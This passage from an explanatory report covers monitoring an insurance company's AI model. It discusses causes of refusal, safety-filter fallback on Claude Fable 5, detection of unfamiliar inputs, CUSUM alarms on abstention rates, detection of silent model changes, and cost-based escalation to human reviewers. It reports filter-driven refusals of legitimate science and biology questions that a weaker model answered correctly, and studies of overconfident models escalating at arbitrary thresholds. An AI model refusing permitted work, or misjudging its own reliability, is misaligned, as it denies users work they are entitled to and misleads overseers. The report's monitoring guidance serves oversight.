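| Son and colleagues | Unsupported and answerable requests | Yes | 0.70–0.79 |
| Itai and colleagues | Questions about invented and real things | No | 0.19 |
| Itai and colleagues | Ambiguous and clear questions | No | 0.09 |
| Du and Hu | Impossible and answerable maths and code | No | 0.09 (0.24 with shared variation) |

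Son and colleagues used only questions that every model refused, so both their directions include whatever activity precedes a refusal. Du and Hu's models recognised the impossible questions but hardly ever refused them, so the recognition direction contains little of that activity. Itai and colleagues chose questions that models should abstain on, whether or not they did, and also found low cosines. The most likely explanation is that recognising a problem and refusing are separate inside a model, but different kinds of refusal have much in common once they occur. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that a model can answer even when its reasoning mentions that a fact is missing.

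Other differences may account for some of the gap. Son and colleagues reported the layer with the highest agreement. Their controls for both kinds of refusal also replaced a problematic target with an ordinary one, and that shared change could make the directions more similar. Du and Hu's main analysis covered only maths and code. A more direct test would use one model and, for each cause of refusal, compare questions it refused with similar questions it answered.

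### Filters outside the model

A filter can block a request before it reaches the model. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but has additional safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes some of them as classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect restricted biology requests and harmful output. When a classifier flags a request, the system can send it to a less capable model, which is called fallback.

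Whether the user sees a refusal depends on how they access the model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, Anthropic's own apps automatically sent flagged Fable 5 requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Its coding tool, Claude Code, recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Software that called Fable 5 directly got a refusal unless its developer had turned on fallback.

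Let f be the share of requests that the filter flags, a the main model's abstention rate on the others, and b the fallback model's abstention rate on the flagged ones. The rate that the insurer sees is

without fallback: f + (1 − f) · a

with fallback: f · b + (1 − f) · a

If f is 8%, a is 4% and b is 5%, the insurer would see an abstention rate of 11.7% without fallback and 4.1% with it, although Fable 5's knowledge is the same in both cases.

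A fallback rate of 8% is realistic for some work. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, a collection of ten tests, mostly on science questions. The rate was 9% on both AA-Omniscience and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Anthropic put the average at under 5% of sessions. Most household claims should trigger the filter less often, but claims about cyberattacks or contaminated water might trigger it more often.

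Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes a high rate of refusals by the filter on biology and cybersecurity questions, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* puts the rate at nearly 100%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI recorded a score of 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

If both scores come from the same run, the questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly make up 37.62% of the total. Another 6.82% of the final answers were wrong, so Fable 5 refused at most 44.44% of the questions. Opus 4.8 was therefore right on at least 84.6% of the refused questions. Difficulty can explain few of these refusals, since a less capable model answered most of the questions correctly.

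A filter can make a more capable model refuse more often. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, another 2026 article in The Batch, reports that biology and chemistry questions trigger fallback on Fable 5 but not on Claude Opus 5, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in those fields. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 refused all of the company's long biology tasks and nearly all the tasks in its biosecurity and therapeutics tests. Refusals were more common in some subjects, including work on pathogens. Fable 5.1 correctly answered some tasks that Opus 5 got wrong.

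Anthropic can also change the filter or the fallback model without changing Fable 5. By August 2026, when the company described its work on the biology safeguards, flagged requests were going to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Either change could raise or lower an insurer's abstention rate.

Fallback also complicates comparisons between versions. Like Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 gave both more right and more wrong answers on AA-Omniscience than its predecessor. Figures that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in September imply that Fable's shares of right and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8 percentage points. But Opus 4.8 had handled 9% of the questions for Fable 5 in the June test, so a change in fallback could have contributed to these increases.

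### Separating the causes

Filter decisions are the easiest cause to identify if the insurer keeps the right logs. For each request, it should record whether a filter flagged it, which model wrote the reply and, where the supplier provides it, the version of the safeguards. It should count filter refusals separately from the model's own abstentions. The log needs an entry for each model call, since one entry per claim may miss a change of model partway through. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, runs sometimes switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 before they finished.

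When the model itself writes the refusal, the insurer can label the reason it gives, as Suresh and colleagues did. The stated reason may not be the real one, so for further evidence the insurer could describe the request to the model in a separate conversation and ask whether it would refuse.

In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) tested whether models could predict their own refusals on 300 requests, ranging from safe to clearly harmful, with two paraphrases of each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly predicted its own behaviour 95.7% of the time, GPT-5.2 88.9% and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%. Accuracy was only 56–79% on requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, which are also the requests for which an insurer would most want a reliable label.

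Confidence ratings were useful for some models. Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest rating for 85% of requests and was right on 98.3% of those, but GPT-5.2 made 80% of its errors at the highest rating. Gondil's main analysis counted partial refusals as refusals. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 56.8%. The requests tested safety boundaries, so the results don't show how well a model can distinguish a refusal made for safety from one made for lack of knowledge.

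Matched controls give stronger evidence because they change one thing at a time. Suppose the insurer takes closed fire claims, some about faulty equipment and some about suspected arson, and matches the two sets of files as closely as it can. It then prepares two versions of each file, one with the second page of the investigator's report and one without it. The table gives invented abstention rates.

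| Claim | Complete file | Page missing |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty equipment | 3% | 60% |
| Suspected arson | 25% | 68% |

If 10% of new files lack the page, the chance that an abstention comes from an incomplete file is

0.1 × rate with page missing / (0.1 × rate with page missing + 0.9 × rate with complete file)

This is 69% for faulty equipment but 23% for suspected arson. An adjuster who sees the same reply in both should therefore look for a missing page in the equipment claim, while in the arson claim the reply is more often due to the subject of the claim.

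The insurer can test for missing knowledge similarly by adding a definition of the manufacturer's damage code to some files. If the model then stops abstaining on those files, it probably abstained before because it lacked the definition. Each version of a file needs several runs, ideally with different wording. In Gondil's study, GPT-5.2 behaved consistently across paraphrases only 75% of the time, so a single changed reply could be due to chance.

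An engineer with access to the model's internal activity could also look for the features in the last layers that differ between knowledge and safety refusals. These features are harder to use than the signal shared by both types. In tests by Son and colleagues, a classifier for the shared signal beat its chance baseline by about 0.45 in AUROC, while one for the type-specific features beat its baseline by only about 0.11.

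Such features may also depend on the words the model is about to write. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined a signal for knowledge refusals in Qwen3-1.7B, which the paper describes as distinct from the signal for safety refusals. Nearly all the knowledge refusals began with a phrase about the model's 2023 knowledge cutoff. The signal mainly reflected that opening and was not a general measure of what the model knew. If a supplier's update changed how refusals usually begin, a classifier that relied on the old opening could mislabel them, so the engineer should retest the classifier on the matched controls after each update.

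## Reading the abstention rate for unfamiliar inputs

Matched controls can help explain why a model abstained on one kind of file. An insurer watching the abstention rate may want to know, more broadly, whether incoming files have become unlike those it tested. The rate can show this only if the model abstains more often on unfamiliar files, and many models abstain only slightly more often on them.

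### Confidence under a change of domain

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained BERT, an early language model, to answer questions about Wikipedia passages from a dataset called SQuAD. They then tested it on an even mix of SQuAD questions and questions from one of five other datasets, which drew on sources such as news articles or web search results. The model answered about 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, but between 18% and 48% of the questions from the other datasets.

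As in Chow's rule, their simplest system abstained when the probability of the model's best answer was below a threshold. Confidence was lower on average for unfamiliar questions, so the system abstained on them more often, but confidence didn't fall enough to reflect the drop in accuracy. Answers with a confidence of 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time elsewhere, so a threshold that suited SQuAD accepted too many wrong answers on the other questions.

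The researchers then trained a calibrator, a small second model that predicts whether the first model is right. It used only the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest answer probabilities. They also trained one version on an unfamiliar dataset, though never the one used in the test. The table shows the percentage of questions each system could answer at a given accuracy.

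| Basis for abstaining | Answered at 80% accuracy | Answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 48.2 | 21.1 |
| Calibrator, SQuAD only | 53.7 | 26.7 |
| Calibrator, SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1 | 29.4 |
| Best possible with this model | 74.9 | 66.6 |

About 70% of the gain at 80% accuracy came from the calibrator before it was trained on any unfamiliar questions. When all the test questions came from one source, the calibrator had almost no advantage over plain confidence. The problem came from mixing sources, which suggests that an insurer should set separate thresholds for household and cargo claims if it can tell them apart.

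Rejecting every unfamiliar question would have discarded many correct answers, since the model answered 40–50% of these questions correctly in most datasets. The calibrator was poor at detecting passages that lacked the answer. On a version of SQuAD that included such passages, it scored 54.0%, against a baseline of 48.9%.

An abstention threshold set in one domain sometimes still works in another. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) set a threshold on one collection of programming problems and applied it to another. The error rate among the accepted solutions stayed largely below the target. The paper treats this as a moderate shift, so the result is only weak evidence that a threshold would still work after a switch from household claims to cargo.

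### Uncertainty and unfamiliarity

Kamath and colleagues trained their calibrator to predict errors. Many other methods instead use a classifier's confidence or internal activity to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this approach is fundamentally flawed. A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs learns whatever features separate the two. An aeroplane may have features that point strongly to one of them, and the classifier will then label it with high confidence. Neither label fits, but the confidence reflects only which one fits better.

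A classifier can be uncertain about familiar inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, each with its own correct label, so a classifier is uncertain about them even though they are familiar. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with pictures of unseen kinds of object, uncertainty separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Unfamiliar pictures of striped textures produced the same levels of confidence as ordinary ImageNet photographs.

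They found the same problem in a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They set a threshold at which 95% of familiar inputs passed as familiar, but more than 95% of the inputs from one unfamiliar dataset also passed, as did more than 92% from another. A detector that flagged 5% of inputs at random would have done about as well. However, the first unfamiliar dataset poses the same task with different sentences, so failing to flag its inputs may do little harm if the model still answers them correctly.

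The usual remedies didn't solve the problem:

- Training several models and measuring their disagreement works less well as familiar training data accumulates, because the models come to agree with one another on unfamiliar inputs too.
- An extra "anything else" category works only for inputs like its examples. A classifier for keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters and mice.
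- Larger models improved slowly. Even for the largest, a classifier trained on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar photographs could not fully separate them.

Estimating P(x), how common an input is, doesn't settle the matter either. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is unfamiliar depends on

P(x | unfamiliar) / P(x)

and the top half of that fraction requires knowing what the unfamiliar inputs look like. An insurer that has never seen a cargo claim doesn't know this in advance.

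*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) agrees that detectors fall well short of a classifier that has seen the unfamiliar inputs, but adds that faulty tests can exaggerate the gap. One widely used benchmark counted a class from the model's own training data as unfamiliar. Correcting this error raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, start from nearly the opposite premise, that detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting wrong answers are both problems of measuring uncertainty. They took two scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs and adapted them to detect wrong answers. On a set of commonsense questions, the scores reached AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.69, compared with 0.63 for a measure based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The gain is modest, and it is compatible with Li and colleagues'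 argument, because if such scores measure uncertainty about the answer, they should be better at detecting errors than at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

### How often language models refuse unfamiliar requests

When a model writes its own refusals, something other than uncertainty may trigger them. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Qwen3-1.7B got about two-thirds of the questions about obscure older facts wrong but refused none of them. All 147 of its refusals were to questions about events after its training cutoff, and it refused 30% of that group. Nearly all the questions in that group name a year, and the paper concludes that this sign that an event fell after the cutoff triggered the refusals. Many of the questions were written to elicit refusals, so the 30% rate may be high. An insurer using this model might see its abstention rate rise every January,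 when claims start to name a new year, but not when it starts receiving unusual claims.

Instructions can make a model more sensitive. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) gave models 21 narrow jobs, told them to refuse anything else, and then asked them exam questions unrelated to the job. The table gives percentages for requests in English. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how many percentage points the abstention rate would rise if 5% of the traffic went off-topic.

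| Model | Refused, within the job | Refused, off-topic | Rise in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.5 | 25.5 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.5 | 56.7 | 2.8 |
| Mistral 24B | 26.9 | 99.9 | 3.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.7 | 80.4 | 4.0 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 1.0 | 99.3 | 4.9 |

The same change in traffic would shift one model's abstention rate four times as much as another's. The shift would probably be smaller for every model if the new requests were cargo claims, which resemble insurance work much more than exam questions do.

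In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a multiple-choice test, Anthropic's models and the Gemini 3 models almost never refused and expressed doubt by stating lower confidence. For models like these, the insurer would have to track stated confidence as well as abstentions. Most of the other models' refusals came on questions that asked for a word from a text, and most of those refusals were about copyright.

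Changing the language is a more realistic test than exam questions. *HealMed* (2026) contains the same 1,000 medical examples in nine languages, and two medical experts checked each translation. The researchers counted explicit refusals in each model's 400 open-ended answers per language. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time overall, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. Those two languages accounted for 14 of its 16 refusals. Newer models almost never refused. Out of 3,600 answers each, GPT-5.4 gave two refusals, o4-mini one and Gemini-3-Flash none.

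The table shows GPT-4o's refusals alongside two measures of how other models performed. The accuracy figures are averages across 14 models on fixed-choice questions. The last column covers ten models' open-ended answers, which another model judged.

| Language | GPT-4o refusals | Accuracy compared with English | Answers scoring below 3 out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.00% | – | 10.3% |
| Thai | 0.25% | −5.9 points | 22.8% |
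| Swahili | 1.50% | −15.4 points | 47.2% |
| Zulu | 2.00% | −28.9 points | 59.7% |

Refusals and errors both increased, by very different amounts. *HealMed* doesn't report GPT-4o's accuracy, so it can't show whether GPT-4o refused the questions it would have got wrong. It also cautions that refusals may reflect a supplier's policy. Medical experts checked the judge's scores only in Chinese, Japanese and Thai, so the Swahili and Zulu figures in the last column are less certain.

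The newer models seldom needed to refuse. GPT-5.4's open-ended answers, for example, scored 4.31 out of 5 in the six languages with more training material and 4.35 in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. *HealMed* reports no refusal counts for the models whose answers deteriorated most, which were open or specialised medical models.

Even GPT-4o's refusals would be hard to notice in an overall abstention rate. If a tenth of an insurer's files switched from English to Zulu, the rate across all its files would rise by only 0.2 percentage points.

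### Setting a limit for the daily rate

Suppose the insurer's model normally abstains on 4% of files and handles 1,000 files a day. If the files are independent, the standard deviation of the daily rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.04 × 0.96/1,000) = 0.0062

or 0.62 percentage points. A common rule raises an alarm at three standard deviations above normal, which is 4% + 1.86% = 5.86%, or about 5.9%. In practice that means 59 or more abstentions in a day. Chance alone would produce so many on about one day in 400. Real files are less independent than this, since one storm can bring in hundreds of similar claims, so the insurer should compare the formula with the spread of its own past rates.

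Now let a share s of the files move to a new group. If the model abstains at rate a on the old files and b on the new group, the overall rate becomes

(1 − s) · a + s · b = a + s · (b − a)

If 5% of files become unfamiliar and the model abstains on 30% of those and 4% of the rest, the overall abstention rate is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 30% = 5.3%. If instead 2% of files move to a topic that the model refuses 90% of the time on safety grounds, the overall rate is 0.98 × 4% + 0.02 × 90% = 5.7%.

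| Change | Files affected per day | New rate | Chance of an alarm on a given day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.0% | 0.2% |
| Unfamiliar files | 50 | 5.3% | 22% |
| Sensitive topic | 20 | 5.7% | 42% |

Neither change reaches the limit on an average day. The sensitive topic affects fewer than half as many files as the other change but raises the rate more, and those files may be familiar in every other way. The size of a rise therefore doesn't indicate how much unfamiliar material has arrived.

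Pooling a week of files tightens the limit. With 7,000 files, three standard deviations are 0.7 points, and either change would push a full week's rate over the 4.7% limit about 99% of the time or more. The drawback is that the insurer has to wait up to a week for the result.

### Detecting small changes that last

Change-point detection is a compromise between daily and weekly limits. It adds up evidence from case to case or day to day and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. In the position paper *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues that companies should monitor deployed language models this way and names refusal behaviour as one thing to watch. The paper reports no experiments.

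The best-known method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), dates from 1954. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which applies it to the steps of a model's reasoning, gives the rule as

S₀ = 0, and Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Zₜ)

where Zₜ is the logarithm of how many times more likely the latest observation is after the change than before it. The max stops a long quiet period from building up credit that would delay a later alarm.

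For the insurer, with x abstentions in a day and a suspected rise from 4% to 5.3%,

Z = x · log(0.053/0.04) + (1,000 − x) · log(0.947/0.96)

A normal day with 40 abstentions contributes −1.8 to S, and a day with 53 contributes +2.0. Suppose four consecutive days have 55, 52, 50 and 57 abstentions. None of them reaches the daily limit of 59, so that limit triggers no alarm. But S climbs from 0 to 2.6, 4.3, 5.4 and 8.6. With a threshold of 6, which on average allows at most about one false alarm in 400 days, CUSUM raises an alarm on the fourth day.

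Evidence from language models is mixed. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applied a learned version of CUSUM within single answers to find where a model starts inventing things. At the same false-alarm rate, this method flagged an invention after 11–13 tokens, compared with 31 for a method that scored each token separately. Those delays cover only the inventions that it caught.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested detectors on streams of conversations, with much worse results. With thresholds set for a 5% chance of a false alarm, the best configuration detected 6.7% of the changes. Performance had begun to decline at the first turn, so the data that defined normal behaviour already contained the problem. An insurer could make the same mistake by measuring its 4% baseline in a month when a scanner was dropping pages. It should take the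 baseline from a period when people checked a sample of the files.

### Why a flat rate is not reassurance

A detector based on the abstention rate cannot find a shift in the inputs that does not change that rate. In the formula above, the rate changes by s · (b − a), which is zero whenever the model abstains equally often on the old and the new files, no matter how many new files there are.

Suppose 30% of the insurer's files become cargo claims. The model abstains on 4% of cargo claims, the same rate as for household claims, but 40% of its cargo answers are wrong, compared with 7% of its household answers. The overall abstention rate stays at 4%, while the error rate among the answers rises from 7% to about 17%. If the model abstained on only 1% of cargo claims, the overall abstention rate would fall to 3.1%, which a manager might mistake for an improvement. Qwen3-1.7B followed this pattern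 when asked about obscure facts, making many errors and never refusing to answer.

Changes can also cancel out, for instance when an update makes the model more likely to answer at the same time as difficult files arrive. To rule these cases out, the insurer has to check some of the answers.

### Monitoring errors with a few human labels

Human checks are expensive, so Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, supplement them with labels from another model. Their estimate of the error rate is

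human rate on checked files + η · (machine rate on unchecked files − machine rate on checked files)

where "machine rate" is the error rate according to the labelling model, and η sets how much weight its labels get. Suppose that adjusters check 100 answers and find 10 wrong. The labelling model marks 7 of the same answers wrong, and 8% of another 1,500. With η = 1, the estimate is 10% + (8% − 7%) = 11%. The labelling model is too lenient, but it is equally lenient on both groups, so on average the bias cancels. This requires the checked files to be a random sample.

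The method averages these estimates from the start of monitoring and calculates a lower bound, Lₜ, on the true average. It raises an alarm when

Lₜ > U₀ + ε

where U₀ is an upper bound on the normal error rate and ε is the increase that the company will tolerate. The lower bound allows for repeated checking, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit chosen in advance. Zhang and colleagues generally set that limit at 25%, which is loose for a company that has to investigate each alarm.

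In one experiment, researchers monitored a small model that answered exam and commonsense questions. Each step included one question with its true answer, as a stand-in for a human check, and 15 questions without true answers. Harder questions began arriving at step 200, and the average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 when using only the true answers.

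A better labelling model helped more. With GPT-4.1 and a weight that adapted to how well its labels matched the true answers, the alarm came at about step 450 on average. With the weakest labelling model and a fixed weight, it came at step 528, hardly earlier than with no machine labels. Even the best result leaves a delay of 170 steps, which is more than a week for an insurer that checks 20 answers a day.

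Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole record, since months of good results dilute a sudden deterioration. The insurer could restart the average every month, but each restart brings another chance of a false alarm. Dropping the human checks is riskier. In a similar test on images, a method that used no true labels failed to raise an alarm.

### Detecting an unannounced model change

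Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe a cheap way to find out whether a supplier has changed its model. They send the model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities that the supplier returns for the likeliest tokens. These vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the method repeats the request and averages. For two dates, with āᵢ as the average log probability of token i,

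S = average over tokens of |āᵢ(first date) − āᵢ(second date)|

If one token's average moves from −1.2 to −1.5 and another's from −2.0 to −2.1, S is 0.2. A program judges whether that is more than noise by shuffling the samples from both dates many times and counting how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much.

The researchers tested this method on 290 altered versions of five small models. It separated altered from unaltered models with an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test that used algebra questions and 0.670 for one that compared longer replies. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 and $146 for the other two tests.

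They also monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses through which software calls a model, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They contacted four suppliers, and none confirmed a specific change, although one replied that it makes changes regularly. Thirty-four of the suspected changes affected models with public weights, which users might expect to stay the same.

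The method needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned them. It can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. It would probably also miss a change to a separate safety filter, since the letter "x" shouldn't trigger one.

A supplier might also send only some requests to a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026) used a few hundred requests to detect when 10% of replies came from a substitute model, and it stayed within its false-alarm limit on all 26 honest endpoints tested.

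### What to check when the rate moves

There is little field evidence on how best to investigate an alarm. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources and found none that covered a whole system, from incoming data to the decisions people make with the output. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 had no formal evaluation and only nine reported an evaluation in live use. A sensible order is to start with the causes that records can quickly confirm or rule out and end with the vaguest one.

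The insurer should check the model version first, because a change there can affect every file. It should compare the logged versions of the model and of the instructions it gives the model, and then rerun a fixed set of old files. Suppose that among 1,000 old files the model now abstains on 30 that it used to answer and answers 8 on which it used to abstain. The files are the same, so they can't explain the shift, and chance would produce such an uneven split less than once in 1,000 tries. The insurer should also make sure that the program counting abstentions hasn't changed.

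The next thing to check is whether filters are affecting the abstention rate. The request logs should show whether the share of flagged requests has risen or whether a different fallback model is answering them. If the logs don't record this, a cluster of identically worded refusals is a useful clue that a filter is involved.

A change in the mix of topics can raise the abstention rate even when the model abstains on each topic as often as before. Suppose it abstains on 25% of suspected arson claims and 3% of all others. If arson claims grow from 4.5% to 10% of the total, the overall rate rises from 4.0% to 5.2%. To test for this, the insurer multiplies each topic's old abstention rate by its new share of files and adds up the results. If the sum matches the new overall rate, the change in mix explains the rise.

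If it doesn't, the insurer should count missing fields, pages and attachments with ordinary software and compare the totals with those from before the alarm. A rise confined to files from one office or one upload form suggests a technical fault.

Unfamiliar content is the last cause to check because no record identifies it directly and each of the other causes can look like it. By this stage, the insurer has examples of the new files, which the detectors in the study by Li and colleagues lacked. It can train a simple classifier to tell this month's files from those in its original test set, then read the ones the classifier separates most easily. These may be Portuguese cargo claims, or household claims on a redesigned form. Adjusters should then mark a sample of the model's answers to these files, including files on which it didn't abstain, because the model may handle the new form well.

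## Deciding which cases go to a human reviewer

Once adjusters have marked a sample of answers, the insurer can estimate how often the model is wrong when it hedges and when it doesn't. To turn those error rates into a rule for escalation, it also needs to know the cost of a review and the cost of acting on a wrong answer.

### The cost threshold

Let p be the chance that an answer is right, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c the cost of a review. Acting on the answer costs (1 − p) · L on average. If the reviewer always reaches the right decision, escalating costs c. The insurer should therefore escalate when

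c < (1 − p) · L, which rearranges to p < 1 − c/L

If a review costs 5 and an error costs 20, a case should go to a reviewer when the model's answer has less than a 1 − 5/20, or 75%, chance of being correct. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) calls this the standard cost-loss model and cites a version from 1977.

Suppose the model answers 10,000 claims and hedges on 15% of them. Hedged answers are wrong 40% of the time and the others 8% of the time.

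| Rule | Reviews | Cost of reviews | Errors left | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate nothing | 0 | 0 | 1,280 | 25,600 | 25,600 |
| Escalate hedged answers | 1,500 | 7,500 | 680 | 13,600 | 21,100 |
| Escalate everything | 10,000 | 50,000 | 0 | 0 | 50,000 |

Hedged answers are right 60% of the time, which is below the threshold, so reviewing them saves money. Reviewing a plain answer costs 5 but prevents an average loss of only 1.6, because plain answers are right 92% of the time.

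The insurer only needs to know whether the error rate for each hedge is above or below 25%, the threshold at which review is worth its cost. If 40 of 100 marked hedged answers were wrong, the true error rate is probably between 30% and 50%, which is entirely above the threshold. If 8 of 20 were wrong, the range is 19% to 64%, which includes the threshold, so the insurer should mark more answers before it decides.

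The threshold also rises with the stakes. When an error costs 100, it rises to 95%, and even plain answers need review. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) makes this point about individual fields in a financial document, and adds that confidence in a small unit doesn't carry over to the whole. If a claim depends on ten fields, each 99% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, all ten are right only about 90% of the time.

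Real reviewers make mistakes too. With r as the chance that the decision is still wrong after review, the same paper's rule becomes

escalate when p < 1 − r − c/L

Suppose adjusters catch 80% of errors and introduce none. For hedged answers, r is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, which lowers the threshold to 67%. Escalating these answers is still worthwhile, but adjusters miss 120 of the 600 errors in them, which raises the total from 21,100 to 23,500. If adjusters caught fewer than 62.5% of the errors, reviewing hedged answers would cost more than it saved.

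### When the model decides whether to escalate

An insurer could skip these calculations and tell the model to escalate whenever it is unsure. The model would then apply its own threshold. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured that threshold in eight models from four families.

The tests used records of real human decisions. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each test had two turns. In the first, the model received the case and a statement of how accurate a simple rule was on such cases, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans, and then made a prediction. In the second, the model received its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate the case to a human.

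Every model escalated less often as the stated accuracy rose. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's results and found the accuracy at which that model would escalate half the time. They call this the implicit threshold.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
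| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% |

A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if the rule were always right. Neither model size nor family predicted the threshold. For example, the two GPT-5 models' thresholds differ by 38 points.

Given the insurer's costs, acting too often and escalating too often both waste money. A review costs 5. Acting on an answer that is 65% likely to be right costs 7 on average, but Qwen3.5-9B would usually act on it. Acting on an answer that is 85% likely to be right costs only 3 on average, but Llama 4 Maverick would usually escalate it.

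The researchers also removed the statement about accuracy to estimate the accuracy implied by each model's escalation rate. If a model escalated as often without the statement as it did when told 85%, they took its self-estimate to be 85%. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy averaged 75–80%. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78% only because large errors cancelled out. Its self-estimates were as much as 38 points too low on loans and as much as 27 points too high on toxic comments. The method assumes that a model keeps the same threshold when the statement is missing, so these self-estimates are less direct measurements than the thresholds.

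Overconfidence and a low threshold for skipping review are separate faults. Mixtral was overconfident but still escalated most cases. Overconfidence matters even when the company sets the threshold itself. If a model overstates its chance of being right by 10 percentage points, a 75% cut-off lets through answers with only a 65% chance of being right.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to move two models towards a threshold of 75%, which is again the right one when an error costs four times as much as a review. The table shows how often each model made the cheaper choice.

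| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Telling Qwen the costs helped little unless it could also reason at length. Even with the best combination, GPT-5-mini made the more costly choice about one time in eight.

Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that read the accuracy from the prompt, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with 1. The model then chose correctly almost every time, including on film preferences, which the training had left out. But when the prompt gave no accuracy, the model made one up, typically 75–85%. Its overall score on the two tasks tested fell to about 84%, and at the cost ratio of four it was right only 48–68% of the time. The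 training had taught it to calculate whether to escalate, but not to estimate how likely it was to be right, which is what an insurer most needs to know.

A model that decides for itself when to escalate is therefore applying a threshold that nobody at the insurer chose, and that threshold can shift when the model changes. It is safer to have the model report its answer, hedges and reasons, and let the insurer's software apply the threshold. If the model must decide, the insurer can measure its implicit threshold in the same way and repeat the test after each update.

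### Combining hedges with other signals

A rule that escalates every hedged answer doesn't distinguish a polite "probably" from real doubt. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a small second model to predict from several signals whether an LLM's answer was right. The LLM's task was content moderation, judging whether a post or video fell into a category such as violence.

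The first model had to reply with one of four codes: no, yes, inconclusive evidence or inconclusive definition. The last two are abstentions. Inconclusive evidence means that the material doesn't settle the question, and inconclusive definition means that the moderation policy doesn't. The second model, a simple linear one, predicted the chance of a correct judgement from the probabilities of the most likely codes, the first model's stated confidence, and whether the first model had abstained. If that chance fell below a threshold, the system sent the case to a human reviewer.

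On a set of English texts, the combined predictor separated GPT-4o mini's right judgements from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the best single signal. Out of about 900 judgements, the number escalated fell from 331 to 148, and the reported figures imply that reviewers would have caught roughly as many errors.

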